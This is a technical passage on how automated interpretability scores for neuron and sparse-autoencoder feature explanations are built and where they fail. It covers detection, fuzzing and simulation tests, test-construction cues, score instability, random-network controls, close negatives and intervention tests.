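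In EleutherAI's first results, released in July 2024, the fuzzing scorer largely agreed with detection on firing passages but did badly at recognizing wrong marks, even though those marks were on random words. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model. In the later paper, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with simulation scores across 600 features, compared with 0.44 for detection. The tests therefore have something in common, which could include a bias.

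Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection or fuzzing. These figures assume only five passages per feature and a simulator that writes out every prediction. Reading predictions from the model's probabilities instead narrows the gap. For 100,000 features with 100 passages each and a 70-billion-parameter scorer, Chen cites estimates by Paulo and colleagues of $3,600 for simulation and $588 for detection.

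Paulo and colleagues also tried two tests in which the scorer gives no answer. One measures how much more an explanation raises the probability a language model gives to firing passages than to non-firing ones. The other uses the explanation as a search query and checks whether firing passages rank above the rest. The search test can be the fastest of all, but its rank correlation with simulation was only 0.33, and the probability test's was 0.20.

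### Why "animal" scores as well as "pet"

Detection penalizes a broad explanation for wrongly accepting non-firing passages, but a small random sample rarely includes any that it would accept. Of the 999,000 sentences on which the pet unit does not fire, 9,000 (0.9 percent) mention an animal. The chance that five random non-firing sentences include at least one of these is 1 − 0.991⁵, or about 4 percent.

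Five non-firing passages is a realistic number. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features and their explanations, stores the results of past fuzzing tests, and those Chen examined for GPT-2 have 20 firing and 5 non-firing passages each. (Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, which defines the score, gives the setting as 100 of each.) Detection with 20 firing passages, 5 non-firing passages and a scorer that makes no mistakes would treat three labels for the pet unit as follows.

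| Label | Firing passages accepted | Non-firing passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pet" | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| "animal" | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 in about 96% of tests | 1 in about 96% of tests, usually 0.9 in the rest |
| "dog" | 12 of 20 on average | 5 of 5 | 0.8 on average |

The test easily catches the narrow label but almost always misses the broad one. More random passages would not help much. With 100 of them, the chance of including at least one bear or cow rises to about 60 percent, but each mistake lowers the score less, so the average score of "animal" stays at 0.995. Real scorers make enough errors to hide a difference of half a percentage point.

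Fuzzing is no better at separating "pet" from "animal". If "stove" is marked in a passage about a cat, both labels correctly imply that the mark is wrong. When the wrongly marked examples come from other passages, as on Neuronpedia, "animal" can lose a point only if a passage mentions a wild animal and one of the random marks falls on that word.

EleutherAI acknowledged the problem in its original post, describing simulation, detection and fuzzing as "biased toward recall" and random counterexamples as a weak signal for precision. Paulo and colleagues later wrote that detection measures both precision and recall. Detection is designed to measure both, but the same paper lists the choice of non-firing passages as something that still needs work.

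The post proposes several ways to replace random counterexamples with closer ones. A tester could take passages that activate a feature whose direction is similar to the unit's, swap the words that activate the unit for synonyms that do not, or search for passages whose meaning is close to the explanation. EleutherAI tried the first method but left the results in an appendix, because similar features often fire on the same text and so some of the supposed counterexamples also activated the unit. Language models were also poor at writing text that almost fits a description in 2024, which made it difficult to have them write the counterexamples.

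EleutherAI tested one direct check on precision. It gave a model each of 300 explanations and asked for ten sentences that should activate the feature. For many explanations, the sentences did not activate it. The writing model may have caused some of these failures, but others probably occurred because the explanation left out a necessary condition. Detection on random text would have missed that omission.

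### Scoring without the explanation

A detection or fuzzing score should reflect how much the explanation helps the scorer. Chen examined whether a program could do well on the same items without using the explanation or even the text. A program can do this if the software that builds the test treats firing and non-firing passages differently.

The main evidence comes from 1,001 fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of a GPT-2 small autoencoder. The firing passages are 17 tokens long, and the software cut them out around the point of strongest activity. In 91.3 percent of them, that point is the middle (ninth) token. The marks therefore nearly always include the ninth token in firing passages, but rarely do in non-firing ones. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models given the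 explanation on the same test.

The first figure is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the results. If the marks on non-firing passages were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, a margin that could be due to chance.

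A second rule only counts the marks, without using those positions, and reaches 0.969. Firing passages have 1.9 marks on average, and non-firing passages have 3.6. The software marks a token in a firing passage only if its activity is at least 30 percent of the passage's maximum, but it sets the number of marks on non-firing passages by counting every active token.

Chen found such cues in other software too, in different forms:

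- Newer Neuronpedia results for Gemma 2 use passages of 127 tokens with the strongest activity anywhere, so the rule about the middle token scores only 0.552. The counting rule scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models. This comparison rests on 27 tests of 12 features.
- EleutherAI's current software puts a mark at the same position in every non-firing passage. Answering yes whenever that position has no mark scores 0.978.
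- The same software draws the passages for explaining and testing with the same random seed. As a result, 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature were also among those that the explainer had seen.

SAEBench, a set of standard tests for autoencoders, uses detection on unmarked passages, so no rule based on marks can work there.

The best balanced accuracy any such rule can reach from the marks alone is ½ × (1 + D), where D is the largest difference between firing and non-firing passages in how often their marks meet some condition, such as including the ninth token. If firing passages meet the condition 96 percentage points more often, a rule can reach 0.98. If the software marked non-firing passages with patterns copied from randomly chosen firing ones, D would be zero on average and every such rule would score 0.5. Chen derived this repair but did not build a test with it.

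### What a simulation score is made of

Simulation has a related problem, because top-and-random sampling makes some passages much more active than others. A scorer can earn part of its score by recognizing the active passages, without knowing which words in them activate the unit. Chen splits the simulation score r into two parts to measure this:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

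Here η² is the share of the variation in the unit's real activity that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The correlation r_b compares each passage's average activity with its average prediction, and r_w compares what remains at each token after subtracting those averages. The first term of the sum therefore measures success within passages, and the second measures it between them. If a prediction assigns the same number to every token in each passage, η̂ = 1, so the first term is zero and the score is at most η.

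On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published predictions averaged 0.160. Someone who knew only the average activity of each passage would have outscored GPT-4 without knowing which words mattered. OpenAI's files list the five strongest passages first, so their order contains part of this information. Predicting activity on those five and none on the others scores 0.227. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this rule, and Chen thought of it only after examining the data. The comparison still helps show how little a score of 0.160 requires.

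The formula can also change what a difference between scorers means. On the same neurons, Jev, a newer commercial model, scored 0.197, which is 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of the difference came from better predictions of which passages were active overall, and only 0.010 from better predictions within passages.

### Do scorers use the explanation?

To test whether language models take the shortcut, Chen looked for items on which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. The first 50 features yielded only 16 of these per scorer. The models correctly accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 firing passages without a mark in the middle, and correctly rejected all 5 non-firing passages with one. This suggests that they were not relying on the middle token, though 16 items are few. Their accuracy tended to be higher on features for which the counting rule also worked well, so they may have partly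 used the number of marks.

A more direct check is to give the scorer an explanation that belongs to a different feature. If the score stays high, it doesn't depend on the explanation. In Chen's detection test on 50 features, Jev's balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 with the right explanations to 0.504, about chance, with shuffled ones. Two small open models of a similar kind failed the check because their simulation scores on OpenAI's neurons were near zero with both the right and the shuffled explanations.

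Chen also removed the position cue by cutting 64-token passages from web text so that the strongest activity could fall anywhere. Each of 49 features had about five such passages and five random ones. The best rule that always predicts activity at one fixed position scored 0.015 on these passages. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and 0.285 of the 0.331 came from predictions within passages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. Prediction from an explanation therefore works without the position cue, but the scores are lower than on Neuronpedia's passages, where Jev averaged 0.478 on the same features.

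Part of that drop may have other causes, since the new passages were longer and more of them were random. The drop also matters less if every feature's score falls by a similar amount. A test that Chen specified in advance did not show that the cue changes which features look best explained. Jev's two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732, while the stored-passage scores had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the middle-position rule's scores.

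This result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The test used only one scorer and one autoencoder. When Chen tried the test on artificial rankings that mixed real quality with the position cue, it first detected the cue at a weight of 0.6, and detected it every time only from 0.7. The test would probably have missed a cue that determined a third of the ranking.

Scorers trained on such data are a greater concern. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict where features fire, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83 percent of that. On the cleaner passages, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193, because it had mostly learned how the test passages were cut.

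### Repeating the test

Even a scorer that uses the explanation may give a different score the next time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much scores change when researchers vary four things that should not matter much:

- The corpus, which was one of four: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the autoencoders were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia and computer code.
- The draw, meaning which 10 of a feature's 100 strongest passages the explainer and scorer receive. There were five draws.
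- The explainer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation.

The study covers simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth measure called purity. To measure purity, a scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept, and a program checks whether the feature is most active on the highly rated passages. The study summarizes stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the variance between features divided by the sum of the variances between and within features. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score in one run barely helps predict its score in the next. The paper counts any ICC under 0.5 as poor. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

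| What varies | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing hardly changes the scores from three of the four measures, as one would hope. It does change fuzzing scores, which is a bad sign for a test of meaning. Every measure does poorly when the draw changes, even though all the draws come from the same 100 passages.

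A low ICC across corpora is easier to justify, because a feature for legal terms may really have a clearer pattern in some corpora than in others. But the paper finds similar instability between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

Average scores do not show these changes. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, even though individual features moved up and down the ranking. With about 250 features, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as random lists would, or less. Choosing the "best explained" features for further study is therefore largely random.

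Comparisons between types of autoencoder are also less reliable as a result. In simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance in scores and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent. The type mattered most in detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 11 percent and the corpus for 50 percent. If a paper reports a small improvement from one corpus and one draw, the improvement may be due only to the sample.

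Chen's results show that prediction scores can be more stable than this. Estimates from splitting each set of passages in half suggest that the rankings of Chen's 49 features could have agreed at around 0.9, even with only about ten passages per feature on the cleaner data. The most likely reason for the difference is that Chen kept each explanation fixed, whereas every new draw in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also produced a new explanation. Its ICC for draws therefore combines noise in the scoring with real differences between explanations. A low ICC can also arise when the features have nearly equal scores, because there is then little variance between them.

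Another reason to be cautious about the paper's simulation results is that it describes simulation as a prediction for each token, but under its printed prompt the scorer gives one number per text. This task is easier and coarser than OpenAI's, and token-by-token predictions could have a different ICC.

Chen found that ten passages are too few for one kind of decision, choosing between rival explanations of the same feature, such as "pet" and "animal". Neuronpedia had at least two explanations for each of the 49 features. When Chen split one set of passages in half, the best explanation differed between the two halves for 25 to 31 percent of features.

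*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* states that it tests reliability, not validity. A measure can return the same wrong answer every time. For example, detection with random negatives would give "animal" a score close to 1 on repeated draws.

### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

High scores can also mislead when the explanations are correct. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on normal Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders trained on versions of the same models with random weights, which have learned nothing and write gibberish. For each autoencoder, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 100 randomly chosen features and was then used to run the fuzzing test on its explanations.

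In the largest model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control condition, in which the researchers replaced the numbers that represent each token in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token occurred. In the random networks, the same numbers always represent a given token, so a feature can still fire on a particular word. That is apparently enough for a high score, because a unit that fires only on "stop" is easy to explain whether or not the network has learned to do anything with the word.

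Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from early layers to late ones, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed low, and features fired on only one or a few tokens. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference.

The score arguably worked as intended, since it measures whether an explanation predicts a feature's activity, and "the word stop" does predict it. The mistake is treating a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues write that autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models, but that average scores cannot establish that they do.

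The finding also has limits. Earlier work by Anthropic researchers on single-layer models found that scores did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random networks among their smaller models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. They tested only one family of models and used only one explainer.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. It fixed parts of the autoencoder, such as its feature directions, at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test that edits the language model's behavior, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones, so the problem is not confined to explanation scores. Some training does seem necessary, since Paulo and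 colleagues found that autoencoders left entirely at their random starting values scored slightly below ordinary neurons and far below trained autoencoders.

### What to report beside a score

A balanced accuracy of 0.84 could come from a good explanation, a cue in the test, a lucky draw or a feature that fires on a single word. Several other measurements help distinguish these cases, and most take little extra computation.

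| Report | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Shares of firing and non-firing passages judged correctly, given separately | Whether errors come from a narrow explanation or a broad one |
| How the non-firing passages were chosen, and how many there were | A test too easy to catch broad explanations |
| Accuracy for each range of activity | An explanation that covers only the strongest examples |
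| Score of the best rule that ignores the explanation and the text | Cues in the way the test was built |
| Score with another feature's explanation | A scorer that does not use the explanation |
| For simulation, the part of the score earned within passages | Credit for recognizing active passages only |
| Scores from several draws, with the ICC | Results that depend on the sample |
| Corpus, explainer and scorer, with versions | Differences in method that look like differences in quality |
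| Score for the same method on a randomized network | High scores from single-word features |

Chen treats a score as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions. It must beat every rule in a list fixed beforehand, on the same items, and it must fall to the level of those rules or below when a shuffled explanation is used. The language models' score of 0.838 on Neuronpedia fails the first condition. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* suggests repeating the test with new draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Its reporting checklist covers the corpus, sampling, draws, explainer and stability, but omits the scorer, which the study held fixed. The scorer should be included because Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller one gives lower scores.

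Which checks a researcher needs depends on the claim. To compare two autoencoders, a researcher needs the repeated draws and the randomized network most, because the differences between autoencoders are small. Someone who wants to rely on one explanation can skip the randomized network but needs more test passages for that feature, and some of them must not be random. If the feature fires on pets, the label "animal" would score well above a shuffled explanation, get nearly the same high score on every draw, and do equally well in every range of activity. Only passages about animals that are not pets would lower its score.

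## Testing an explanation with chosen inputs and interventions

A random sample rarely contains the passage that would prove an explanation wrong, so researchers can look for one deliberately. If they suspect that a unit labeled "animal" responds only to pets, they can find or write sentences about bears. They can also change the unit's activity while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

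### An audit of GPT-4's best explanations

Huang and colleagues ran the first audit of this kind in 2023, on the explanations that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They counted about 1,700 explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8, somewhat more than OpenAI had announced, and drew 300 of these at random.

One way to test an explanation is to treat it as a set of strings. The set for "years between 2000 and 2003" includes "2000", "2001" and so on, as well as phrases such as "the year before 2002". The explanation is right if the neuron fires on every string in the set and on no others. The set is infinite, so a test can cover only part of it, and the result can depend heavily on which strings are chosen.

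Each explanation can fail in two ways, so the researchers collected two kinds of test sentence:

- To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. If the neuron does not fire on a listed word, the explanation covers too much.
- To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fires, and had GPT-3.5 decide which of them fit the explanation. Any that don't fit show that the explanation covers too little.

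The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found that over 95 percent were valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it processes tokens rather than letters, so they used a simple program for those cases. They also removed ambiguous sentences.

The explanations had a mean precision of 0.64, a mean recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. On average, a neuron did not fire on about a third of the test strings that its explanation covered, and the explanation missed half of the strings on which the neuron fired. These were GPT-4's best explanations by its own measure. They still did far better than explanations paired with random neurons, which had an F1 of zero.

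F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so among these neurons a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation. Part of the reason is that simulation uses only a few random passages, which seldom reveal that a label is too broad. If a neuron fires only on "2000", for example, the explanation "2000 and 2001" will usually get a perfect simulation score. In Huang and colleagues' test, half of the examples for that explanation would contain "2001", so its precision would be 0.5.

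The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and two measures that agree well over their full range can appear unrelated in such a narrow band. The low recall is partly explained by the audit counting any activity above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI presented a high score as evidence about a neuron's strongest behavior. A label that describes only strong activity would have lower recall in this audit without contradicting OpenAI's claim. The test set also pools the two kinds of sentence, so the recall figure depends on how many of each it contains and is not an estimate for ordinary text.

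The individual errors are more informative than the averages. The neuron labeled "days of the week" in the earlier example did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence. The days it misses have no "on" before them, and it also fires consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on", so part of what it detects is a grammatical construction.

Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible [or drastic] impact on the economy". The neuron was about equally active on both kinds, so it seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. GPT-4's label was too narrow, and adding "or major" would have fixed much of the problem. Among 100 explanations with false negatives, at least six left out the opposite of the concept they named. In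 most of the others, the neuron fired on something unrelated but coherent, as neurons with several meanings do.

### Close negatives

Huang and colleagues' method for false positives depends on which examples GPT-3.5 happens to list. Another approach is to look for close negatives, or hard negatives, which are real sentences similar to ones that activate the unit but that do not activate it.

Close negatives can reverse the ranking of two labels. In the detection test described earlier, with 20 firing passages about pets and 5 random non-firing ones, "animal" nearly always had a balanced accuracy of 1 and "dog" averaged 0.8. Suppose the tester replaces the random passages with five close negatives, four of which mention a bear, a cow or some other animal that isn't a pet. A scorer using the label "animal" wrongly accepts those four, and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.6, while "dog" still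 averages 0.8 and "pet" still scores 1.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) developed a test of this kind because they found that explanations of SAE features tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They select the negative sentences by similarity. This refuted explanations more effectively and exposed biases in existing methods. Their explainer also breaks each explanation into components and revises it step by step along the branches of a tree, and both changes improved the explanations. Components also help with scoring, because a counterexample can refute one of them without discrediting the rest.

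In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), George Ma and coauthors used constructed inputs to test features that researchers would select as "reasoning" features because they are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. When they inserted a few words that typically accompany reasoning into text that contained no reasoning, 45 to 90 percent of the features became active, depending on the setting. A random sample of ordinary text would seldom contain those words without reasoning, so it would seldom reveal that the words alone can activate many of these features.

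A score from close negatives depends on how close the negatives are, so two studies with different selection rules will get different scores for the same explanation. The score does not measure accuracy or precision on ordinary text: "animal" scores 0.6 with close negatives, but its precision on ordinary text is 0.1. Very close negatives can also make it unclear what the label means. If the unit is inactive on a sentence about a stuffed cat, it is debatable whether that counts against "pet". Close negatives are therefore best for comparing explanations of the same unit on the same sentences.

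### Inputs made to fit a label

Some tests have a generative model produce every positive example. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) does this for image-model neurons, whose labels are often too unusual for any existing photo collection to cover. It prompts an image generator with a neuron's label, then compares the neuron's activity on the generated pictures with its activity on a control set of ordinary photographs.

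*CoSy* reports two scores. One is the AUC, computed from the neuron's activity on generated pictures and controls. The other, the mean activation difference (MAD), also reflects the size of the gap between them:

MAD = (mean activity on generated pictures − mean activity on controls) / standard deviation of activity on controls

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on final-layer neurons, which have known labels. The correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 in four image models, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. Generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same thing. The test can therefore distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, but this check does not show whether it can distinguish a correct label from one that is slightly too broad.

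The researchers then compared three labeling methods on hidden neurons in six models. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which both choose from listed concepts, had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN, which writes free descriptions, never averaged above 0.65. But INVERT has an advantage in this test because it picks its labels by maximizing AUC, the same measure used to score them. MILAN produces labels such as "white areas" that an image generator struggles to draw, so its low scores may be partly due to the generator. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a good explanation should be understandable enough to illustrate. The test is still used, for example in *LINE* (2026), a newer method for labeling vision neurons.

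For text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a language model use a feature's description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. This test is lenient because one strongly activating sentence can be enough to pass. Even so, the labels on Neuronpedia passed for only 46 percent of 1,080 features from three models. SAE features are inactive on most text, so in many of the failures probably none of the first five sentences activated the feature.

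### Is the label at fault, or the feature?

When a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its label, a better label may not exist. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* investigates this without using the label. Its test, described earlier, has a language model imitate texts that activate the feature. The activating texts replace a perfect explanation, one precise enough to produce new texts indistinguishable from the originals.

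The main experiment sampled 10,000 of the about one million features in an autoencoder trained on a layer of Gemma 2 2B. The study removed features that were too rare or that stopped firing on shortened texts, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of them also did well on the new test, but 82 (6 percent) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

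A blinded check suggests that the new texts were good. Human judges rated 62 texts that had failed to activate the features they were written for, mixed with real activating texts and texts written for other features. The judges called 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 percent of the real activating texts. They rated only one failed text as seemingly unrelated.

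Feature absorption is one known cause of labels that are too broad. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so a general feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra if the autoencoder also has a feature for algebra. The label "mathematics" is then too broad, even though the feature fires only on mathematics. Adding "except algebra" could fix this label, but if a feature skips texts for no apparent reason, no short description will have high precision. The label should then include a warning about how often the feature fires.

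The 6 percent figure does not apply to SAE features in general. The filters may favor simple features, and in autoencoders of this size they removed 79 percent of the sample. The study also found that, across seven types of autoencoder, the average share of new texts that activate a feature falls as autoencoders get larger.

### Why generated inputs favor narrow explanations

Suppose a model writes ten sentences for each of the labels "dog", "pet" and "animal", and the test counts how many activate the pet unit. All the sentences for "dog" and "pet" will succeed. If three of the sentences for "animal" are about bears and whales, that label scores seven. The test correctly penalizes the broad label, but it gives "dog" the same perfect score as "pet", and "Labrador" would do equally well. A label can only lose points for what it includes, so the narrowest label is the safest. A system that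 maximizes this score to improve its explanations would be rewarded for excluding any case that might fail.

The writing model adds to the problem by covering only part of a concept. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A model writing examples might use "don't" every time, so the test would never check the feature's behavior after "won't". The prompt can encourage this partial coverage. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell their model to choose sentences that it is confident will work, to take the description literally without generalizing, and not to worry about covering every group. They also require the sentences that shouldn't activate the feature to be completely unrelated to the description.

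These omissions sometimes hide the fault in a broad label as well. If a model asked to write about animals starts with dogs and cats, "animal" may also score ten out of ten. That depends on which model writes the inputs, whereas the narrow label "dog" will always pass. To detect that "dog" is too narrow, a tester needs inputs that were not generated from the label. Huang and colleagues, for example, searched real text for strings on which a neuron fires.

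### Four measures that separate the errors

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines both sources of text with an intervention. It gives each description four scores, and their pattern indicates what is wrong with the description.

| Measure | What the test compares | Main error behind a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activity on sentences written from the description and on random real text | The description is too broad or leaves out a condition |
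| Responsiveness | Activity on real texts that a model rates as expressing the concept and on texts rated as not expressing it | The concept does not go with higher activity |
| Purity | The same rated texts, with a check on how many of the most active ones express the concept | The description is too narrow, often because the unit has several meanings |
| Faithfulness | How often the model writes about the concept when the unit's activity is changed and when it is zero | The description is wrong about the unit's effect |

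Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUC − 1|. An AUC of 0 scores as well as an AUC of 1, because a neuron may signal a concept by becoming less active. If the random texts leave an SAE feature at zero and ties count as half, the AUC is (1 + p) / 2, where p is the share of written sentences that activate the feature. Clarity then equals p, the same quantity as in the ten-sentence test above.

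Purity uses average precision, with the unit as the detector. This precision therefore corresponds to what was earlier called the explanation's recall.

One of the paper's examples is a feature that fires on the idiom "under someone's belt" but is labelled just "belt". Sentences written from that label are mostly about clothing and do not activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the strongly active texts all contain the word "belt" and few texts in the sample mention an ordinary belt. The label would have passed on either of those scores alone. Another feature's label covers its main concept, but the feature also fires on other things, which only the purity score shows.

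The separation is imperfect. Responsiveness and purity also fall if the rated sample includes texts that fit a broad label but don't activate the unit, as happened with one feature in the paper. A low purity score can therefore come from either kind of error, and the clarity score helps identify which.

Puri and colleagues used the measures to check neuron labels for Llama 3.1 8B from the research lab Transluce, which had chosen among candidate labels by simulation score. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. In the top tenth by simulation score, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than average, and purity was worse than average. These results, from a newer model, agree with those of Huang and colleagues and show that simulation tends to overlook activity outside the labeled concept.

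SAE features showed the opposite fault. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, they had higher purity than neurons (0.69 versus 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 versus 0.67). A cluster of features had descriptions that were close to the right concept but not exact enough to activate them. Clarity fell further, to 0.46, in an autoencoder with four times as many features. Puri and colleagues suspect that finer features are harder to describe. That is probably only part of the reason, because *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found a similar decline without using descriptions.

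### Swapping a neuron's activity

Even an explanation that perfectly predicts a unit's activity does not establish what the unit does for the model. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, which run the model on one prompt while setting a neuron's activity to the value it had on another prompt.

Their worked example uses the prompt "The year after Y is", with different years in place of Y. Take a neuron whose explanation is "years":

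1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activity.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activity with the recorded value.
3. Read the model's answer. If the neuron carries the year for this task, the answer should be 2001. If it is still 2024, the neuron does not.

In symbols, where b is the prompt being processed, s is the prompt that supplies the activity, and a is the neuron:

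answer(b, with a set to its value on s) = answer(s)

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds. A task qualifies only if the model answers all of the task's prompts correctly without intervention, which rules out failures caused by the model being unable to do the task.

The reported experiments used other tasks, such as completing "The capital of Canada is" and putting verbs into the past tense. Each task had 256 prompt pairs. The researchers chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27 percent of the total. They swapped groups of neurons whose explanations named the concept, rather than one neuron at a time, starting with those that had the highest simulation scores and gradually adding more.

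They compared the groups chosen using GPT-4's explanations with two others of the same size. One contained random neurons. The other contained neurons whose recorded activity was high on the relevant words, such as names of countries, and low on the other words in the prompts. Swapping this last group changed the answers far more often than swapping the neurons chosen by explanation, which did about as well as random neurons on every task except numbers, where they did somewhat better.

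### When one neuron does nothing

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way. A defender of the explanations can reply that such a change was never likely, because the model may spread a computation over many neurons. Each neuron would then contribute only a little, and the others would still produce the original answer when one is replaced. The test is also strict because it considers only the model's top answer. A neuron that makes an expected answer such as 2001 somewhat more probable, but not the most probable, counts as having no effect.

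The paper's own results support this reply. Swapping all the neurons in a layer had strong effects, especially in the first layer, where the 20 percent of neurons whose activity best matched the concept accounted for 80 percent of the effect. That 20 percent was still hundreds of neurons. Another experiment used a weighted sum of several neurons' activity, with weights fitted to the concept, to predict whether an input fit an explanation. Sixteen neurons with similar explanations reached an F1 of 0.73, and sixteen random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so information about a concept is apparently available in much of the layer.

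SAE features, which are directions made up of many neurons, should then have larger effects than single neurons. The faithfulness scores in *FADE* fit that prediction, averaging 0.16 for SAE features and 0.01 for neurons in the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers multiplied a neuron's current activity but scaled an SAE feature from its highest recorded activity, which can be a much larger change. The faithfulness score also uses only the most successful of several settings, so chance variation raises it, and it doesn't capture the effect of units that suppress a concept.

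The reply therefore works for single neurons, where a null result is weak evidence against an explanation, but it does not fully account for the group result. If GPT-4's labels had identified the neurons that jointly represent a concept, swapping a large group of them should have worked better than swapping a random group of the same size. The researchers selected the group chosen by activity using the words in the test prompts, which may explain some of its lead. It does not explain why the neurons chosen by label did no better than random ones.

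### Right about the trigger, wrong about the effect

EleutherAI found a clear example while labeling features from a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies. One feature fires on prepositions, conjunctions, punctuation marks and other common tokens. The label "function words and punctuation" would describe these triggers accurately, but it would omit the feature's effect on the output, which is to promote "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. An investigator searching the labels for signs of gender bias would therefore miss a feature that makes the model more likely to write about a woman.

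A better description of the triggers could not easily fix this, because the triggers are much harder to describe than the effect. The feature probably fires where the model is about to choose a pronoun. To predict that from the text, a scorer would have to work out what the model will write, which amounts to repeating the model's computation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways to write such descriptions. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token:

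w = W × LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, W is the output matrix, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and w contains one number per token. The tokens with the highest numbers are the ones the feature promotes most directly. The explainer summarizes the top and bottom 50 tokens. This takes very little computation, but it doesn't account for what later layers do with the feature. The second method, TokenChange, forces the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and finds the tokens whose scores change most, so unlike the first method, it measures the effect of an intervention.

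To test a description of a feature's effect on output, the researchers steer the model with the feature and let it continue openings such as "I think". They do the same with two random features. A language model then reads the description and all three sets of text and picks the set that best matches the description. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed this output test and the five-sentence input test described earlier, for SAE features from the feed-forward layers of two models. The margins of error are up to 2.9 percentage points.

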